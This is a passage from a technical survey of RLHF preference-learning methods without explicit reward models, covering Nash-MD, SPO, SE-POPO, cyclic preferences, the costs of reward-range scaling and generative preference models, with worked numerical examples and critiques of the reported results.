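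In a further test, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the episode below a limit. SPO learned to earn more in the first three quarters, but the reward-model method did not. The judge's preferences came from a single score for the whole trajectory, and the reward-model method failed to represent them because it scored each step separately. The result therefore doesn't rule out a different reward model that could represent the task. All these judges were programs, and ten comparisons per trajectory would be a lot of work for people. Swamy and colleagues suggest collecting human comparisons in batches or using a learned preference model.

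### Circular preferences with shared features

Nash-MD needs a preference model that works for new responses. Lee and colleagues study one that describes each response by a list of features, as in a linear dueling bandit, but doesn't add them up to a score. With two features, $u$ and $v$, the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(u(y)\,v(y') - v(y)\,u(y')\big)$$

If $v$ is 1 for every response, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with $u$ as the score. If $v$ varies, the model can also represent cycles. Setting $(u, v)$ to (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−0.18, −0.85) for C reproduces the running example. The general version, the *generalised bilinear preference model*, lets every pair of features affect the outcome of a duel. As in the linear case, the learner can predict the outcomes of duels between new responses.

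Lee and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm that fits the model to all past duels, plays the equilibrium of the fitted game, and repeats. They prove that the penalty makes the policy's disadvantage against its best opponent shrink with the square of the estimation error, so halving the error reduces the disadvantage to about a quarter.

The regret bound over $T$ rounds grows as $d^4(\log T)^2/\beta$, where $d$ is the number of features. An earlier bound for the same kind of model contains the factor $e^{9/\beta}$, which is about $10^{39}$ when $\beta = 0.1$. The improvement requires the extra assumption that the learner can explore responses with sufficiently varied features. The learner must also know the features and the link function, and be able to solve the fitted game. Unlike Bradley-Terry, the model allows circular preferences, but it still assumes a particular pattern in the table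 of probabilities.

### Tasks that go on for a long time

SPO gives every step of a trajectory the same reward, which gives little information about individual actions when the trajectory has thousands of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) propose another setting, the *Markov decision contest*. The judge compares single moments, each a state and an action, rather than trajectories. One policy beats another if the moments it produces in the long run win by a positive margin on average.

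Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some optimal policy chooses actions using only the current state, provided that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. If the environment and the preferences are known, a linear program can then find such a policy exactly. The usual way to solve a game would consider every deterministic policy, and the earlier task with 20 states and three actions has billions of them. The linear program for a task of this size has 81 variables and 141 constraints.

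For larger tasks, their algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, gives each moment a reward equal to its average margin over the moments that the current policy produces. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then estimates the long-run effect of each action. They compared the algorithm with Swamy and colleagues' method on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them 2,048 steps long, and concluded that theirs learned significantly faster. As evidence, they report that its confidence interval for learning speed was above the other method's or overlapped it in 12 of the 13 tasks. Overlapping intervals don't show an advantage, so this result does not establish their conclusion.

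In 11 of the tasks, the algorithms also received the exact difference in reward between two moments, which is much more informative than a win or a loss. The other two tasks had circular preferences. In one of them, a moment of a robot's walk beat another if it was better on two of three features, the same rule the buyer of flats used.

This setting requires people to judge isolated moments, which is often harder than judging outcomes. It also excludes preferences that depend on history, such as not wanting a tour guide to visit the same museum twice, unless the state records that history.

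### When the judge is a learned model

Nash-MD replaces the reward model with another trained network. That network can also be wrong about unfamiliar responses, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

Munos and colleagues reply that a preference model is less sensitive to where its data came from. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible preference model gives the correct probability for every pair in the dataset, however rare, whereas misspecified Bradley-Terry scores still depend on the mix of pairs. A developer can therefore keep the model and add new data as the policy changes. They concede that with limited data, a preference model will also be more accurate where it has seen more comparisons.

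The two approaches differ less if the designer keeps refitting the reward model. A Bradley-Terry model fit to pairs of responses from a policy reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy, so a model refit after every small update would rank responses in the same order as SPO's reward. Swamy and colleagues similarly suggest that reward-based methods may reach the equilibrium on average if they collect new comparisons often enough.

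Unlike a reward model, a preference model can also favour whichever response comes first, as some AI judges do. The bilinear model rules this out, because swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the link function's input. With other models, the designer has to average the predictions over both orders.

### Policies that go round in circles

Training can cycle even with a perfect judge. In the running example, a learner that always trains a policy to beat its previous one goes from A to C to B and back to A. Smaller updates don't necessarily prevent this, since the latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium while only the average policy converges.

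Nash-MD prevents this in theory by mixing the reference policy into the opponent. Hedged Policy Iteration can train a final network to imitate the average behaviour of all its policies. Neither guarantee fully applies to large neural networks. The language-model version of Nash-MD uses a fixed mixing weight and only approximates the opponent, so its developers still have to test whether it has converged.

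### Is the equilibrium the right goal?

An equilibrium policy may randomly vary its answer to the same question. Chatbots usually do this anyway, but it could be unacceptable in a system that recommends medical treatment. If the designer needs a single answer, one option is to choose the answer whose highest loss rate against any other answer is lowest. In the running example that is C, which loses to B 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy loses at most 50% of the time to any opponent, so always choosing C raises the worst-case loss rate by ten percentage points.

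Munos and colleagues argue that choosing randomly among responses can represent a divided population better than always giving the same one. In their example, three groups have preferences that together form a cycle. If the groups make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses about a third of the time. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same response, and a small change in group sizes can change which one. This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, standard RLHF would give the responses 37%, 30% and 33% of the time, because their scores are nearly equal.

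The equilibrium can also differ from the policy with the highest reward, even if the Bradley-Terry model is true. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. The second is best by either standard if the policy is unconstrained. If the policy has to give the first response twice as often as the second, mixing those two gives an average score of 0.73, higher than the third response's 0.69, but the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The constraint is artificial, though a strong KL penalty can have a similar effect.

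The two goals can conflict because a large lead in score raises the average reward a lot but counts as only one win. Random outcomes can also cause this conflict. In Xu and colleagues' example of three policies that form a cycle, the von Neumann winner plays A 24% of the time, B 5% and C 71%. Its average reward is 0.265, while always playing C would earn 0.30. Wang and colleagues note that the two goals agree if hidden scores exist and the environment is deterministic. Otherwise the designer has to choose between winning most comparisons and earning the most on average.

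The equilibrium does have an advantage when users have different scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, and examines how well a method trained on everyone's comparisons satisfies users on average. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average score and the average score of the policy it learns. A distortion of 5 means that the policy's average score can be as low as a fifth of the best achievable.

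The results depend on $b$, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in score. For large $b$, the distortion of Nash learning is about $b/2$, and no method can guarantee less. The distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $b$ even without a KL constraint. With the constraint, it grows exponentially with $b$ or has no limit, depending on which pairs people compare.

Sharper choices make the problem harder because comparisons then reveal less about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose one response is worth 0.6 to 60% of users and nothing to the rest, while a second is worth 0.5 to everyone. The second has the higher average value, 0.5 against 0.36. When the sharpness parameter is $b = 10$, the second response wins 56% of comparisons, so Nash learning selects it. When $b = 20$, the first wins 53%, so Nash learning selects the first instead.

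Lower distortion is a worst-case guarantee, so RLHF can still do better for a particular population. In the earlier example with five annotators, the von Neumann winner is C, the majority's favourite, while the reward model ranks A first. If a first choice is worth 1 to an annotator, a second choice 0.5 and a third choice 0, A is worth 0.7 on average and C 0.6.

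## What is lost by dropping the reward model: labels, reuse and generalisation

Methods without a reward model can make weaker assumptions about people, but many of them need new judgements for all the behaviour they try. A fitted reward model can score behaviour that nobody has judged. How much judging this saves depends on how many comparisons the model needs before its scores are accurate enough to use.

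### Asking people only when the scores disagree

Wang and colleagues place a *preference-to-reward interface* between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm requests a reward for each trajectory, just as it would if the task had a reward function. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, and one trajectory, $\tau_0$, that a random policy produced at the start. It handles each request in four steps:

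1. If the trajectory already has a label, return the same label.
2. Otherwise, calculate the trajectory's lead over $\tau_0$ under every reward function in the set. If all the leads nearly agree, return one of them as the reward.
3. If they don't agree, ask people to compare the trajectory with $\tau_0$ several times, and convert the share of wins into a lead with the inverse of the link function.
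4. Return this lead as the reward, and remove the reward functions that fit the measured leads badly.

Suppose three candidate reward functions are left and the tolerance is 0.1. For one trajectory, they give leads over $\tau_0$ of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.53. These agree to within the tolerance, so the interface returns a reward without asking anyone. For another trajectory, they give 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so people have to compare it with $\tau_0$. If it wins 60% of the time, its lead under the logistic link is 0.41, and only the second function remains.

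Wang and colleagues prove that this works with any algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in $C$ episodes, even if every reward is wrong by up to $g$. If the initial set contains the true reward function and the designer knows the link, the algorithm still needs only $C$ episodes with the interface. The number of comparisons is at most about

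$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

up to logarithms. Here $\alpha$ is the link's smallest slope, and $d$ is the *eluder dimension* of the set of reward functions. This is roughly the number of trajectories the learner may have to ask about before it can predict the rewards of the rest. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is about the number of features.

The number of episodes doesn't appear in this formula. If the environment is hard to explore, the learner has to run more episodes but doesn't need more judgements. Learning a more accurate policy takes more judgements, because $g$ shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

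The bound can be large for some tasks. For the earlier task with 20 states, three actions, five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where people compare single actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the formulas give 750,000 episodes and about 230 million comparisons, ignoring constants. The learner needs this many because it has to measure 60 unrelated rewards very precisely. The corresponding formula for PEPS, which never estimates a reward, gives 150,000 comparisons, though under different assumptions about preferences.

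The result changes when the environment is large but the reward depends on only a few features. Estimating the reward then saves judgements. For example, with 10,000 states, ten actions, ten steps and a reward that depends on three features, the formulas give 10 billion episodes but only about 2.3 million comparisons.

Wang and colleagues compare the interface with two more obvious designs. In the first, people judge every trajectory, so their work grows with the number of episodes, and training has to pause for each judgement. The second fits the whole reward function before training starts, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Without good initial data, this requires exploring the environment thoroughly, including parts that a good policy would never visit. With the interface, the reinforcement learning algorithm does the exploring, and people judge only trajectories that the algorithm produces.

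Ranking $K$ trajectories at a time could reduce the number of requests by a factor of up to $K$. But Wang and colleagues' proof treats one ranking as several independent comparisons of the same two trajectories, and they doubt that a person ranking many copies of two trajectories would judge each copy independently.

### Who has to judge new behaviour

The table compares when each method needs judgements. It assumes that people do the judging, although most of the experiments used programs.

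| Method | When people judge | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with one round of data | Before policy training | Fixed in advance |
| DPO and IPO with a fixed dataset | Before policy training | Fixed in advance |
| Nash-MD with a fitted preference model | Before policy training | Fixed in advance |
| Interface of Wang and colleagues | When plausible rewards disagree | Limited by the complexity of the reward |
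| BSAD | Throughout training | One for every two batches of episodes |
| ZPG | At every update | One per judge for each pair of trajectories |
| Game with final-state preferences | Throughout training | One for each pair of episodes |
| SPO without a preference model | Throughout training | About ten per trajectory |

Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't always mean more labels. DPO needs no judgements during training because it never evaluates its new responses, which leaves it open to the over-optimisation described earlier. Nash-MD evaluates new responses with a fitted model of preferences. The methods that need labels throughout training have no fitted model of any kind to replace the judge.

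Scores are easier to reuse than pairwise predictions. A reward model can choose the best of 64 responses by scoring each one once, whereas a preference model would need 2,016 predictions to compare every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes the same point about models that only accept pairs.

### Learning from one comparison per response

A reward model can score new responses only under the assumption that similar responses have similar scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows how much depends on this assumption by comparing reward models with chatbot leaderboards. One leaderboard used more than 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward-model training, each response typically appears in only one comparison.

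If every response had its own unrelated score, comparing responses in separate pairs would provide far too little data. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but $N$ responses in separate pairs provide only $N/2$. Nothing would connect the scores in one pair with those in another. The reward network connects them by calculating each score from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response. Sports analysts do something similar when they predict a new team's strength from its players and funding.

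Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a neural network of this kind can predict preference probabilities accurately. Their bound on the error shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-s/(s+d)}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the length of the embedding, and $s$ reflects how smooth the true preference probabilities are and how they behave near 0 and 1. With $s = 2$ and an embedding of ten numbers, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With 1,000 numbers, it takes about $10^{150}$ times as much. The theorem therefore can't explain why reward models work with large embeddings. They presumably work because preferences depend on far fewer properties of the text, which the theorem doesn't assume.

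The same reasoning suggests collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts, since a network that scores embeddings doesn't need both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that these comparisons can be more useful than comparisons within a prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons would also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, which comparisons within a prompt can't do. But a person may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a correct proof, and their choice may depend more on the prompts than on the responses.

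### When the better response always wins

Under the logistic link, large differences in score take many comparisons to measure. Suppose two good responses lead a poor one by eight and nine points. They beat it 99.97% and 99.99% of the time, so people would have to compare each of them with the poor response about 40,000 times to tell which is better. If people compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 73% of the time, and about 20 comparisons would be enough. If both leads grew by a point, the number of comparisons needed with the poor response would grow by a factor of about 2.7.

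Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential terms in earlier bounds to the difficulty of inferring reward differences from win probabilities. The error in an inferred reward difference is roughly the error in the win probability divided by the slope of the link function, and that slope falls exponentially as the difference grows. This matters most for questions with one correct answer, where the better response should win almost every time.

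Wang and colleagues' interface has the same weakness, because it compares every trajectory with a baseline from a random policy. If good trajectories score ten points higher than the baseline, $1/\alpha^2$ is about 485 million. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the number of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent in stages. In each stage, one response in every pair comes from the policy being trained and the other from a fixed opponent. The trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next stage.

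To see why this works, let $R$ be the largest possible difference in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response leads its opponent by at most one point, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win probability. At first the opponent may be too weak for this condition to hold. But a policy that beats a weak opponent almost as often as the best policy does must itself be better than that opponent by some fixed amount. After about $R$ stages, the opponent is good enough. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is then at most about

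$$\frac{d\,R^7}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times a term for the size of the set of reward functions and some logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features.

The seventh power is still large. With a range of ten points, $R^7$ is 10 million, while $e^R$ is about 22,000 and $e^{2R}$, the rate at which $1/\alpha^2$ grows, is about 485 million. $R^7$ stays above $e^R$ until the range exceeds about 21 points, where the weaker response wins less than once in a billion comparisons. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks as training gets longer.

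A bad choice of opponent can stop a learner from making progress even when the differences in reward are small. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one response worth 1 and two worth 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, favours responses whose lead over a fixed comparison policy is uncertain. If that policy always gives the good response, VPO favours the two poor ones, because how they compare with the good one is still uncertain. But VPO draws both responses in each pair from its current policy, so it mostly compares the poor ones with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty.

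The policy has at least about a one-in-six chance of staying at least half a point below the optimum for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner considers possible. If $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is about 240 million rounds.

Drawing the second response from the reference policy doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Li and Yan's other example, the reference policy almost always gives a poor response, and two much better responses differ by two points. Both nearly always beat the poor response, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better. The proof guarantees only a shortfall of 0.01 with probability 1/64, but that shortfall can last for exponentially many rounds if the reference policy is poor enough.

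Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures uncertainty relative to the current one. The opponent therefore improves along with the learner. Regret grows as

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

over $T$ rounds, and the bound is polynomial in all the other quantities. The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, can stay fixed here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' theorem. But the result covers a fixed list of responses to a single prompt, and one term grows with the square of the length of the list, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

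Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to many prompts and very flexible reward functions. Like the contextual algorithms described earlier, their algorithm pairs the response with the highest estimated score with a promising but uncertain opponent. If both responses are nearly optimal, their scores are close, and comparisons are informative because the link function is steep for small score differences. A good opponent is therefore useful even if users only see the first response.

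For rewards between $-B$ and $B$ that are linear in $d$ features, their bound on regret is about

$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2}$$

The first term, which eventually dominates, no longer contains an exponential factor. The second still does, and it can remain the larger of the two for a very long time. With ten features and $B = 2$, the terms become equal only after about 8 billion rounds, and with $B = 5$, only after about $3 \times 10^{21}$. The algorithm also has to search all plausible reward functions and responses in every round, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is demanding.

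A learner that only has to win comparisons can avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range. Within one stage of SE-POPO, the bound on the shortfall in win probability doesn't depend on that range. But winning comparisons is an easier goal than earning high reward, since a learner can win 99.9% of comparisons with a weak opponent and still have a large shortfall in reward.

### Direct methods tested on a language model

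Chen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to compare SE-POPO with two other direct methods: iterative DPO and exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the optimistic version of DPO described earlier. All three started from the same model, used the same prompts and collected new comparisons in three rounds. The table shows the final win rates.

| Method | New prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts, same judge as in training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
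|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

SE-POPO came first every time, but it led iterative DPO by only about one point when the judge was the same as in training. Its largest lead was on the public benchmark, which uses a different judge and which Chen and colleagues consider a poor guide to the quality of a training method. Its responses there were also about 4% longer than iterative DPO's. On nine academic tasks, SE-POPO was best on four, iterative DPO on three and XPO on two.

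A second experiment used iterative DPO to test the effect of the opponent. In one version, both responses came from the current policy, and in the other, one came from the starting model. After the third round, the win rates were similar (91.2% and 89.4%), but the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table swaps these two rewards, as the accompanying discussion and the main results make clear.) Comparisons with the starting model taught the policy to beat that model, but not to improve much further.

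The judge in training was a fitted reward model, so these direct methods used a reward model to collect labels, though not to update the policy. No policy in the experiment was trained with PPO on an explicit reward, so the results compare ways of exploring and don't show whether a separate reward model helps or hurts.

In another comparison, giving each response a single score did not clearly make a model worse at predicting preferences on four benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes DeepSeek's results for two 27-billion-parameter models, a Bradley-Terry reward model and PairRM, which reads both responses together. PairRM was 5.4 points more accurate on Reward Bench and 0.3 points more accurate on another benchmark, while the Bradley-Terry model led by 2.5 and 1.9 points on the other two. The paper leaves Reward Bench out of one of its averages because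 of data contamination. Without it, the Bradley-Terry model averages 64.3% and PairRM 62.9%.

The paper's own method keeps a reward model but gives each response a probability distribution over ratings. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. This allows cycles of preferences, as in the earlier example of policies with random rewards. To pick the best of several responses, though, the designer still has to reduce each distribution to one number.

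The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% across the four benchmarks, between 2.9 and 7.4 points above the earlier models whose published results the paper quotes. Those models differ in size and training data, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the distributions.

Comparisons show which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. The paper also addresses this limit by adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which tie the ratings to an absolute scale. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this changed the average accuracy by less than half a point.

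### Is a correct ranking enough?

Sun and colleagues defend reward models against the objection that the Bradley-Terry model is false. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing function of the true reward is enough. They call this requirement *order consistency*. The Bradley-Terry model meets it, and so can an ordinary classifier that learns to tell winning responses from losing ones.

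The classifier is simpler because it can score one response at a time. If the responses in each pair are independent draws from the same policy, the classifier's log-odds rise with a response's average win rate, so they rank the responses correctly under any increasing link function, and the designer doesn't need to know which one.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs. The runs covered six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of labelling noise, three types of reward model, four amounts of data and five random seeds. They conclude that classifiers are an effective and more flexible alternative to the Bradley-Terry model.

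A correct ranking is enough for *best-of-N* selection, which generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, but not for training a policy. One network has to answer many prompts, and a change that improves some answers may make others worse. Suppose an update raises the true score of one answer from 0 to 1 and lowers another's from 3 to 2.5, so the total rises by half a point. A reward model that outputs the cube of the true score ranks every answer correctly, but under it the first answer gains 1 and the second loses 11.4. Training on that reward would discourage an update that makes the policy better. The distances between scores also matter for the KL penalty and for actions with uncertain results.

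The argument also requires a correct ranking to exist. In Sun and colleagues' version of the noisy-judgement model described earlier, the noise is each annotator's personal bias, and the difference between two biases must follow the same distribution for every pair. This fails if some annotators like brevity and others like detail, since they will disagree more about pairs that differ in length. The Condorcet and Borda winners may then differ. Switching to a classifier would produce the Borda order without settling which ranking is correct.

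### Preferences beside answers that a program can check

Feng, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that training for mathematics and coding can often reward correct answers directly, because a program can check them. Many other tasks have no such check, and their data usually consist of pairs of responses that people have compared. Developers fit preference models to these pairs and use them to supply rewards for RLHF and to select the best of several responses.

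Some of these models now resemble AI judges. A *generative preference model* writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score. Developers have often trained such models by treating each human preference as a checkable answer, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the person and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues found that this training was often unstable and that the resulting models were frequently worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

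Their alternative keeps the Bradley-Terry form. The model first writes its reasoning about one response, and then answers a question such as "Is this response good?" If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average probabilities of "Yes" for two responses over many possible pieces of reasoning, the model predicts that people prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

The score is therefore the logarithm of the average probability of "Yes". Training estimates the averages by sampling several pieces of reasoning for each response. It favours reasoning that makes "Yes" more likely for the preferred response and less likely for the other. As in DPO, pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get more weight. If the average is 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the other, the model gives the correct preference a probability of 67%, and the pair has a weight of 0.33. If the averages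 are 0.8 and 0.1, the weight falls to 0.11. Feng and colleagues argue that methods with a simple reward for agreement lack this weighting, and so overfit pairs they have already learned.

This score has an upper limit because no probability can exceed 1. The model therefore predicts that a response with a 50% chance of "Yes" will lose at most two-thirds of its comparisons, however good its opponent is. To predict a near-certain preference, the model has to give the losing response a very low probability of "Yes", even if that response is acceptable.

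Feng and colleagues tested the method on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematical reasoning, with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs for each. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier ways of training generative preference models. The tests measured how well the models predicted preferences, not how good a policy trained with them would be.
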